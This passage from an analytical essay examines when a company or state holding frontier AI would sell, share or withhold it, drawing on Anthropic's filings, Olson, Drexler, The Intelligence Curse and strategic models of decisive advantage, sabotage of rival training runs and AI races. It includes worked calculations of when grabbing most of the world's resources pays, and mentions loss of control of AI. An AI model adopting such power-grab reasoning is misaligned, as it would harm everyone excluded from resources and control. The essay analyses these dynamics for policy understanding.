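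The gain from keeping AI in-house might outlast a company's lead if customers find it hard to switch. Suppose a company with a six-month lead could earn an extra 10 a month by selling access, or 60 in all. If it instead used those months to build a product that earned an extra 3 a month for three years, it would make 108. If customers left after one year, it would make only 36, less than it would have made by selling access. Legal or accounting software that a firm has built into its daily work may hold customers for years, whereas a programmer can change coding assistants in an afternoon.

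A company with a long lead may also choose not to sell its best model. If it is two generations ahead, it can sell the older of its two models, which is still better than anything its competitors have, and keep the newer one for research. A company only slightly ahead can't do this, because its second-best model is no better than what customers can buy elsewhere. Here the licensing theory seems stronger than Big Technology's account. The leader's advantage over close rivals is also temporary, which suggests that it will delay a sale more often than refuse one permanently.

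OpenAI's use of its GPT-6 Astra model fits that pattern. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and said it had moved some plans forward by six months. This is an executive's praise for the company's own product, but OpenAI did keep the model to itself for a time before selling it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has rejected permanent hoarding and told an interviewer he wanted to put the best models "in everyone's hands".

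Competitors could in theory all refuse to sell, because each would have to pay for customer support and misuse monitoring before its first sale, and a price war might leave none of them with enough revenue to cover those costs. But if only one company sold, it would have the whole market and could charge a high price. Five companies seem unlikely to pass up that opportunity for long without an agreement.

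### Sales as a source of money for compute

Sales can pay for more chips, which the fixed stock of 100 units leaves out. According to Nolan, Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Sacra gives the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter as $9.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of the year went to serving customers. Selling the model thus helps fund research on the next one, and a company that stopped selling would need to find that money elsewhere.

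Anthropic could not go without customers for long. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, but it had agreed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Sacra expects about $447 billion of that to fall before 2031. The available money would cover about a third of those payments and leave nothing for staff. A company might raise more by showing investors what its secret model could do, or use the model to make money from trading or medicines. But replacing revenue of this size would take time, and the payments would continue. A government can fund a project from taxes, so it is under much less pressure to sell.

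A holder that can buy more compute at a low enough price also no longer has to choose between research and customers. Suppose the holder whose 100 units were all worth more in its own laboratory, where another unit is worth 120/(1 + x) when x are in use, can rent extra units for 0.8 each. It will expand its own use to 149 units, where another is worth exactly 0.8. It will also rent a unit for every customer who pays 1, and make 0.2 on each. But if extra units cost 1.5 each, it will rent none and again sell nothing.

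The price at which a company can get more chips, and how soon, therefore matters as much as the chips it already has. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, compared with $433 million in 2023. Supply can evidently grow a great deal over a few years, but it is much less flexible over a few months, which is when a company with a new research model would want more. Anthropic says in its prospectus that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, and that this short-notice compute was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

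In that quarter each dollar of compute brought in $1.72 of revenue, down from $2.08 in the second. But the rule depends on the revenue from the last dollar of compute, which can differ from the average. Revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the two quarters and compute costs by about $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue. This is a rough estimate of what serving customers was worth, because some of the added compute went to research that may bring in revenue later. Still, it suggests that selling was a less attractive use of additional chips than the average implies.

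Money may not be enough to secure the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's description of the market as "intensely competitive". Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI and might put their own needs first. They must also choose whether to sell or keep a scarce resource, in their case chips rather than models. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centres to reduce its dependence on them.

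### Customers who know their own fields

A holder that keeps its model must also be able to use it as well as its customers would. A bank, for example, has lending records, a licence and borrowers who trust it, and a drug company knows how to run clinical trials. This is why excluding more efficient outside firms cost the holder money in the legal research example. Liberty similarly describes the advantage from AI as the quality of the model multiplied by how well an organisation uses it.

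Better AI could weaken this argument. A model that has learned most of what a contract lawyer knows could make up for the holder's inexperience, and the holder could hire lawyers for the rest. The holder would still have to win clients and accept liability for mistakes. A company that tried this in dozens of industries at once might run short of managers while it still had chips to spare.

It would also risk losing the customers it already has. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal. Anthropic's five largest customers provided roughly $8 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, so offending even a few could be expensive. But customers can leave only if another company sells a model good enough for their work, as OpenAI did for Spellbook.

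## Political economy: growing wealth, and whether the holder still needs other people

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up income from customers who know their own fields better than it does. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, that loss might look small beside the new wealth, and so might the benefit of owning a larger share of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk that growth that large would weaken the motive to fight over shares. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes the same argument. Its title refers to futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

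Suppose two parties each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90% of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows to 1,000, the party with 10% has 100, or 200 times what it started with. Drexler concludes that someone who expects thousandfold growth should aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. Taking nearly everything would add little to an already enormous gain and could start a conflict that destroys it.

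### How much risk makes a grab unwise

Drexler gives no figure for the risk that would deter a grab, but a simple example can supply one. The example uses logarithmic utility, as Drexler does, so a party values every doubling of its resources equally, whether from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

Each party starts with 0.5, and the total will grow by a factor of G. One of them can accept half of the larger total in peace. Or it can try to take 90%, with a probability p of starting a conflict that wipes out the growth and returns it to 0.5. Trying for 90% is the better choice if:

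**(1 − p) ln(0.9G) + p ln(0.5) > ln(0.5G)**

This simplifies to:

**p < ln 1.8 / (ln G + ln 1.8)**

The table shows the highest risk of conflict at which the grab is still worthwhile. The last column uses linear instead of logarithmic utility, so the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first.

| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 71% |
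| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4% | 44% |

With 1.5-fold growth, the party should try for 90% even if conflict is more likely than not. With 1,000-fold growth, an 8% risk of conflict is enough to deter it. But a holder with linear utility would still accept a risk of up to 44%, and more growth hardly changes that. A holder that wanted resources for conquest, or to settle as many planets as possible, might have linear utility.

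In the logarithmic case, the extra value of having 90% instead of 50% is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however rich the world becomes. But the amount the party would lose in a conflict grows, from about 0.41 with 1.5-fold growth to 6.9 with 1,000-fold growth. The result therefore depends on the assumption that conflict wipes out the growth. If a failed grab instead left the party with half of its peaceful share, the threshold would be 46% for every value of G. This could be the case in a dispute over an AI economy that already exists, if most of the data centres survived.

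A footnote in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives another reason to expect restraint, which doesn't depend on conflict. Someone who receives $100,000 a year would care a lot about doubling it. Looking ahead from today, the same person would care much less whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year, although logarithmic utility treats the two doublings as equal. This seems right about most people, but the heads of AI companies and governments may be unusually ambitious. The argument also requires them to see the whole gain in advance and make one decision about it. If 1,000-fold growth came as ten successive doublings and the holder looked only one doubling ahead, the holder's first threshold would be 46% instead of 8%.

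The other party's incentives weaken the argument further. After 1.5-fold growth, a party offered 0.15 does better by fighting its way back to 0.5. After 1,000-fold growth, fighting would mean giving up 100 to return to 0.5, so a party that cared only about its own resources would accept the offer. The risk of conflict could then fall along with the threshold. It stays high only if conflict can begin by accident, or if people will resist an unfair share even when resisting leaves them worse off, as many do in bargaining experiments that give them a veto. A holder with a large military lead might face less than an 8% risk in any case.

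### Rank and power over others

Growth does even less to restrain a holder that wants a larger share for its own sake. Such a holder values going from 50% to 90% of the world's resources the same whatever the total. In the example, a failed grab leaves it with half, the same share it gets in peace, so it risks nothing by trying. If a failed grab would instead cut its share to 10%, and it valued each percentage point equally, it would still try whenever the chance of failure was below 50%.

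Drexler thinks growth can make competition for rank less painful. In the talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. But *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic", which is a large exception. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, observes that dictators' palaces cost their societies less than their pursuit of military power, prestige and territory. The Soviet Union spent much of its output on such aims, and a country ten times as rich could have spent ten times as much.

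### Why rulers want their subjects to prosper

A holder that wants power for itself may still depend on other people being productive. The economist Olson came to this idea through a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. Most people in the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang's territory apparently preferred his rule to roving bandits, even though the bandits soon left and Feng taxed people heavily every year.

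Olson argues that a thief who stays has reason to leave people enough to keep working and to protect them from other thieves. Olson calls this kind of ruler a stationary bandit. The ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory because the treasury receives a share of everything its people produce.

The size of that share determines how much the ruler will do for them. Suppose a ruler collects a third of any increase in national income. The ruler then gains from a $10 million road only if it raises national income by more than $30 million. A ruling majority has a larger stake because it also earns income in the economy it taxes. Olson considers a tax rate at which collecting one more dollar reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat who collects a third of national income loses one dollar in other taxes and breaks even. A majority that collects the same third and earns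 another third in the market loses two dollars, so it prefers a lower tax. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income would redistribute nothing to itself.

The same arithmetic applies to access to AI. A government with a one-third tax rate gains by giving its citizens $10 million worth of computing time if this raises their incomes by more than $30 million. A company that can collect only 5% of its customers' gains needs those gains to be 20 times its costs. Under this rule, a government has no reason to give access to foreigners who pay it no taxes, though they may buy exports or own something it wants. A holder with shares in thousands of outside businesses would have more reason to help them than one that only charges fees.

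Olson's ruler also needs to expect a long reign. One who expects to lose power within a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it. Promising not to do this reassures nobody, because an autocrat can overrule the courts that would enforce the promise. The ruler also has a stake only in people who produce more than it takes to support and control them. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep captives, who could not produce enough beyond their own needs to support their guards.

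### Why rulers sometimes block progress

Some rulers have resisted technologies that would make their countries richer, even though rulers can gain from prosperity. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains this with a "political replacement effect", in which a new technology can make a country richer but also weaken the advantages that keep its rulers in office. A ruler who expects to be replaced has little reason to want tax revenue to grow, because someone else would collect it.

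In the model, rulers are most likely to block a technology when they have a good deal of power but could lose it. The invented figures below illustrate why. A ruler who stays in power gets 30 after blocking the technology and 36 after allowing it. A ruler who loses power gets zero.

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying if it blocks | Chance of staying if it allows | Value of blocking | Value of allowing |
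|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly in control | 99% | 97% | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| In control but vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 27.0 | 21.6 |
| Facing strong competition | 30% | 28% | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Vulnerable, with a foreign threat | 63% | 60% | 18.9 | 21.6 |

Only the vulnerable ruler in the second row blocks the technology. A ruler firmly in control can accept it with little risk, and one already likely to lose office has little to lose by accepting it. In the last row, this vulnerable ruler also faces a 30% chance of defeat by a more advanced foreign power if the country doesn't modernise. Blocking then no longer protects the ruler's position well enough to be worth the lost revenue. A foreign threat can therefore lead a ruler to accept a technology that endangers their hold on power at home.

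A government that controls a powerful AI system must make a similar choice about whether to give its own citizens and companies access. Wide access would raise tax revenue, but it could also help the opposition organise, or make a company rich enough to defy ministers. A government confident of its position should be more willing to allow wide access than a nervous one.

Foreign competition may do less to spread the benefits of AI than it did for earlier technologies. A nineteenth-century ruler who wanted modern industry needed factory owners, engineers and literate workers, who could then demand a say in government. But a government can put AI into its army and ministries without making anybody outside them richer. Pressure to keep up with rivals would then speed up AI adoption without giving most people a new claim on its benefits.

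### AI that replaces labour

Olson's ruler protects people because they produce something. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine ask in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) what happens when AI can produce it more cheaply. They argue that governments and companies take care of ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do nearly any job would remove the first reason. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages would gain no revenue from a better school, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

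Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil does not need its people to be productive, but it may still treat them well. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

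Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers such as Oman's to credible threats of revolt. So people can have leverage without being productive if they can endanger the ruler. Drago and Laine doubt this leverage would last, because AI surveillance could find plotters early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that even dictators have needed human police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, a check that automated forces would remove.

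The comparison with oil has weaknesses. Oil stays valuable in the ground, whereas an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of competitors. Competition can also push prices down and pass much of the benefit on to buyers, but lower prices help people only while they have money to spend. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in one respect, because oil runs out and so gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is already trying to do.

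Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Labour has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. As firms replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people would earn a smaller share and direct less of what the economy produces. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but lose their say over where resources go. This could look much like Drexler's world of plenty, with most people holding a small share of an enormous total. In the more severe version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities.

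A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might support people, but point out that it would make citizens depend on the government for money, whereas governments now depend on citizens for taxes. Drago and Laine add that a state that spent heavily on such payments might fall behind one that put the money into more AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories and power grids depend on thousands of suppliers and on public order. If the social decline disrupted them, AI progress might slow and leave holders dependent on human workers for longer.

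### Comparative advantage

According to the principle of comparative advantage, a producer that is better at everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and paying others to do the rest. This is economists' standard reply to the claim that better machines make people worthless, and *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies it to AI.

Suppose an hour of compute can either produce $1,000 worth of research or do bookkeeping that would take a person a day. The holder gains by paying a bookkeeper anything less than $1,000 for the day, even though AI could do the job faster, because this frees the hour for research. As long as compute is limited and has more valuable uses, there is work for people, and it may pay well.

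The same example shows how the argument can fail. If compute became so plentiful that the best remaining use of that hour of compute earned only $5, nobody would pay the bookkeeper more than $5. Cheaper chips don't necessarily have this effect, because new uses for them may keep the value of an hour high. But comparative advantage alone does not determine the wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that it also leaves open how many jobs there would be and who would receive the gains. Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid work remains possible however good AI becomes.

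Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what happens in the long run if compute can do all economically valuable work. Each worker's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to replace them. As compute grows, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. If one unit of compute could do everything people do, and the economy had 999 units, people would earn 0.1% of all income. Output would fall by the same percentage if they all stopped working.

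Wages in this economy need not be lower than today's, so Smith could be right about jobs while Drago and Laine are right about power. A strike that reduces the holder's output by 0.1% is a weak threat, even if the strikers live well. A ruler of the kind Olson describes would also gain very little tax revenue by making these workers more productive.

This conclusion depends on AI being able to take over every task that growth requires. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) relaxes Restrepo's assumption that all types of work are equally hard to automate. Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, is that perception and movement, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough compute, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. The electricians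 who maintain data centres would then have leverage far out of proportion to their numbers, because a strike could stop the machines.

People may also keep a role in checking AI's work, because a company can be liable for the AI's mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that human advantages of this kind will be temporary, since AI also improves the tools for measuring and checking work.

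The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that workers can live on what the holder will pay. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A field could feed 50 families or hold solar panels for a data centre, and its owner would rent it to whoever paid more. Bookkeepers with steady wages could still go hungry if food prices rose enough. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes one forecaster's guess of roughly a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, but we can't yet learn much from economic models about how likely this is.

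### When sharing is cheap but no longer profitable

If people produced little and could not resist, a holder would lose most of its selfish reasons to include them. They could pay only small fees, and excluding them would provoke little retaliation. The holder could instead sell to the owners of land, energy and other AI systems, or use its machines for its own projects.

But the holder would also give up much less by including people. Suppose a holder controlled all 1,000 units in Drexler's example and gave away 1%. The others would receive 10 units, or 20 times the half unit they began with. If utility is logarithmic, the gift would lower the holder's utility by 0.01, whereas going from 0.5 to 1,000 units raised it by 7.6. A holder with even slight goodwill towards other people might consider the gift worthwhile.

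Nobody could be sure that the goodwill would last, and a holder that no longer needed other people would have the same trouble making believable promises as Olson's autocrat. Outsiders can therefore more easily obtain shares in AI companies, voting rights or legal guarantees while holders still depend on them, as AI companies now do for the revenue that pays for their computing. Norway had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

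## Strategic theory: when military advantage turns sharing into a threat

A holder with nearly all of the world's wealth would lose little by giving away 1% of it, provided the recipients could not use the gift against it. A state that shares AI with another state can't be sure of this, because software that improves the other state's factories can also improve its army, and a richer country can afford more weapons. A government may therefore refuse a deal that would make both countries richer.

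Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explains such refusals by states' circumstances, whereas political scientists had previously explained them by what states want. Liberal institutionalists assumed that states care about absolute gains, meaning what each one gets, while realists assumed that they care about relative gains, meaning what each gets compared with the others. In Powell's account, if a state could profit from using force, its partner has to worry about who gains more, because the state could use a larger gain now to attack later. If the losses from war would outweigh the gains, absolute gains determine whether states cooperate.

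### A deal that enriches both sides and weakens one

Suppose a holder and an outsider each have 10 units of resources. Sharing the holder's AI would add 2 to the holder and 8 to the outsider, leaving them with 12 and 18. In a lasting peace the holder prefers 12 to 10 and shares. But suppose they will later fight, and the winner will take everything. If the holder has H and the outsider has O, the holder wins with probability:

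**H² / (H² + O²)**

Without sharing, the holder has an even chance of winning 20 units, which is worth 10 on average. With sharing, it has a 31% chance of winning 30 units, which is worth about 9.2. The losses from fighting are the same in both cases, so the holder excludes the outsider.

If sharing did not affect the chance of war, the holder would share unless that chance was above 72%. But sharing may cause a war. Before the deal, each side has 10 and expects 10 from a war, minus its losses from fighting, so neither attacks. After the deal, the outsider has 18 but expects about 20.8 from a war before subtracting its losses, so it attacks if those losses would be less than 2.8. A holder that foresees this shares only if the outsider's losses would be large enough to deter an attack, and refuses otherwise, although its own goals are the same in both cases.

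A small payment from the outsider could sometimes save the deal. If war were certain and the outsider first handed back half a unit, the holder would have 12.5 units and the outsider 17.5. The holder's prospects would then be worth slightly more than 10, and the outsider would still be far better off than without the AI. The outsider has to pay early, because if it pays in instalments it can stop once it is the stronger party.

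Military strength also matters when nobody fights. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arms influence how states settle disputes, and arming to deter an attack makes living with the status quo less attractive. An outsider that grew stronger through AI might win concessions over a border or a fishing ground without fighting. A holder would have to count both those concessions and the risk of war as part of the added threat.

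### Allies and the number of states

An ally's gain can make the holder safer. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) describes the best-known theory of alliances and trade, which holds that trade affects security by making the partner stronger, and that a military alliance eases this worry. Suppose the holder and the outsider are allies facing an enemy with 20 units. Without sharing, they have 20 units between them and an even chance of winning. With sharing, they have 30, and the same formula gives them a 69% chance. Most of the deal's military value now comes from the outsider's 8 extra units, which made the deal dangerous before.

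Past studies disagree about whether allies trade more with each other, and Long looks to defence pacts for an explanation. The type of alliance plausibly matters, since a partner that has promised only to stay neutral may never use its new strength on the holder's behalf. Sharing is also riskier with a partner that could easily change sides. It should be safer in a world divided into two camps, where allies have fewer alternative partners.

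The number of states also affects the calculation. Suppose the holder judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. With only one other state, the deal above scores 2 − 8 = −6. With eight others, if only one gets the deal, their average gain is 1 and the score is 2 − 1 = +1. If all eight get the same deal, the holder gains 16 and each of them gains 8, so the score is 16 − 8 = +8.

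Duncan Snidal similarly argued that relative gains generally matter less as the number of states grows. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replies that this conclusion depends on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. The example also relies on an average, which can hide the one rival that matters. If only one of the eight states could defeat the holder, the weakness of the other seven does little to make the holder safer. Large numbers are therefore a better reason for a leading AI power to share with dozens of smaller countries than for the United States to share with China.

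### When a distant laggard is the greater risk

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) finds conditions in which a holder should worry more about a country far behind it than about one just behind. In the paper's model, a technology leader and a laggard each divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods, and the technology makes a country better at producing both. If peace holds, each country consumes what it made. If not, they fight over their combined output and divide it in proportion to their weapons.

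A laggard that is far enough behind makes only weapons, because it can get more by taking goods than by producing them. If σ is the chance of peace, this happens when the laggard's technology is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) of the leader's. The cut-off is a third when conflict is certain and a seventh when the chance of peace is 50%. The table applies the model to a leader with a technology level of 12, which can either block a transfer or bring the laggard up to its own level.

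| Chance of peace | Laggard's technology | Leader's payoff if it blocks | Leader's payoff if it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.4 | 9.0 |

When conflict is certain, the leader blocks the transfer of technology to the weaker laggard, which has the resources for few weapons without it. The leader shares with the stronger laggard, which already matches the leader's arms and would use the new technology partly to make goods the leader could capture. If peace is as likely as conflict, the leader also gains by sharing with the weaker laggard.

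Sharing is even less attractive to the leader when the laggard has limited ability to use the technology. If the weaker laggard could only get from 1 to 4 and conflict were certain, sharing would leave the leader with 4 instead of 6, because all of the improvement would go into weapons. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", in which a country stays behind because the leader won't help it.

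The study's data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018 fit the model. Fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards where there was conflict, where the technological gap was larger and where the laggard was less able to absorb new technology. These measures are indirect. The study uses sanctions to identify conflict, and a company might not bother to patent an invention in a country where sanctions prevent it from selling. The model also assumes that a country with slightly fewer weapons gets a slightly smaller share, which would describe AI poorly if a small lead could decide everything.

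### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. The prospect of gaining one can make exclusion worthwhile even when sharing would enrich both sides and leave them equally strong. Suppose the holder has 12 units and the outsider 10, and sharing would bring both to 14. If they later fight as equals, sharing is worth half of the combined 28 units, or 14, to the holder. The value of exclusion depends on how much a lead counts in war. The table shows this by replacing the exponent of 2 in the earlier formula with other values.

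| Power in the formula | Holder's chance of winning if it excludes | Value of excluding | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12.0 | 14 |
| 2 | 59% | 13.0 | 14 |
| 4 | 67% | 14.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 86% | 18.9 | 14 |

The holder does better to share and accept equality at a power of 1 or 2, but to protect its lead at 4 or above.

A decisive advantage also undermines the usual case for patience. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives an example in which each side loses 5 per round if both betray and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, each loses 15 through mutual betrayal but only 3 through mutual cooperation, so building a cooperative relationship seems wise if the game will continue. As the essay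 points out, the game no longer applies to a player that can eliminate its opponent in the first round, because there will be no second round in which to suffer for the betrayal.

It is uncertain whether AI could give anyone such a lead. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would have to improve military power too suddenly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and would also have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise separates weapons that leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it. A state might gain such a monopoly by finding every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that worked.

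*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security leaders, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. The last of twelve planned American missile submarines, which deter an attack only while they are hard to find, would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

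Better science does not immediately change an army, however. Several of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would matter more than the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the outcome. Slow adoption would give rivals time to respond, which lowers the value of exclusion. But neither a government nor its rivals need to be sure of a decisive advantage to act on the possibility of one.

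### Sabotage by excluded states

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state tried to gain a monopoly on advanced AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They argue that everyone would be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, and that its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

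Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder begins with spying on developers' messages and devices. A rival could then covertly degrade a training run, which might pass for an ordinary failure because training is unpredictable. The next step is open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and the last is missiles. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but they estimate that a buried one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

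The threat of sabotage can reverse the holder's choice. In the last row of the table above, exclusion is worth 18.9 and sharing 14. If successful sabotage would leave the holder with 8, exclusion is the better choice only if the chance of that is below about 45%.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A country can wait to retaliate until after a nuclear attack, but a country that fears a rival's superintelligence has to act before the project succeeds, which puts it under pressure to strike early and on little evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what would provoke each kind of attack and to open their projects to inspection. But there may be no clear moment when an ordinary data centre becomes a threat, because AI companies already use their models for part of their research while selling them to the public. A state might also doubt that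 its rival would bomb a nuclear power over a training run.

The threat of sabotage may not lead to much sharing of AI, either. A rival mainly needs assurance that the project won't be used against it, and inspections could provide that without giving the rival the model. Handing over the model might even help the rival sabotage the next one. In exchange for restraint, the holder could offer something else, such as technical knowledge or a share of the proceeds.

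### Racing and the case for joint restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against a US-led race to superintelligence using the assumptions of the race's supporters. They assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid an attack only if China and Russia did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. But the first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, a project this large would be hard to hide, and in a close race the United States might lose.

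Winning would bring two further dangers. A system able to defeat a great power's army could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. Whoever controlled the system could overpower domestic opponents as easily as foreign ones, and the paper considers such power probably incompatible with liberal democracy. It concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it expects the others to. Restraint can hold as long as states can check on one another.

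Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an American bid for monopoly, but they have little faith in a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and a treaty nobody can verify would be ineffective. *The Manhattan Trap* presents verification as more feasible, predicting that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That seems doubtful because companies fund frontier research by selling AI and use the same kinds of chips for both. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips were doing, and a state might fear that this would reveal its secrets.

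Whether states face a trust dilemma depends on how much they fear losing control of AI compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe causes a loss of C, and racing carries a 15% risk of one.

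In a simplified version with two equal states, a mutual pause gives each an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 1 − W/2. A state that races alone and is sure to finish first gets 0.85 − 0.15C. When the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state will keep to a mutual pause only if a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. When the loser still gets half as much as the winner (W = 0.5), the threshold falls to about 0.7.

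A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would lower W and make restraint easier for both sides. It would not solve the problem of trust, because in this simple version each state is still better off racing if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. They believe that fear of catastrophe is growing, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the C in their model is a government's estimate, and a government may fear its rival more than its voters do.

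### When security favours inclusion

Sharing is safer when defence is easier than attack. In the opening example, the outsider with 18 units expected 20.8 from attacking the holder with 12. If each unit of the holder's strength counted for a quarter more in defence, the outsider would expect 17.7, less than it already had, so it would stay at peace even if the fighting itself caused it no losses. The holder could then share and keep its 12 units.

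Hendrycks and colleagues propose spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour attack and could cause catastrophe. They place AI for biology and for hacking infrastructure mostly in the second group, because viruses spread faster than people can develop cures, and water plants may run unpatched software for years. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to defend. The same model could therefore be safe to share with a country that patches its software quickly but dangerous to share with one that doesn't, if criminals there could also get it.

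The holder can also protect itself by keeping the ability to monitor and withdraw access. If cutting off the outsider before a war removed all 8 of the units it had gained, the holder would have 12 units to the outsider's 10, and the holder's prospects would be worth 13. Even if the outsider kept 6 of the 8, as weapons it had already designed or skills it had learned, the holder would do about as well as if it had never shared. Hosted access allows this kind of withdrawal. Exported chips might too, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a chip could estimate its location from the delay of signals sent by several landmarks and disable itself if someone moved it to the wrong country. But an outsider that expects to lose access in a crisis has good reason to build its own system, and making the cutoff more reliable strengthens that reason.

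A common enemy can make sharing attractive even between states that distrust each other, and some governments have given others nuclear assistance partly for this reason. In the case of AI, the common enemy might be a terrorist group trying to make a pathogen. The United States and China would both gain from better tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and neither could use them to do the other much harm. A general model that could design the screening tool might also design the pathogen, so the two governments would have more reason to share the tool than the model.

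## Formal models of a leader that can share or withhold

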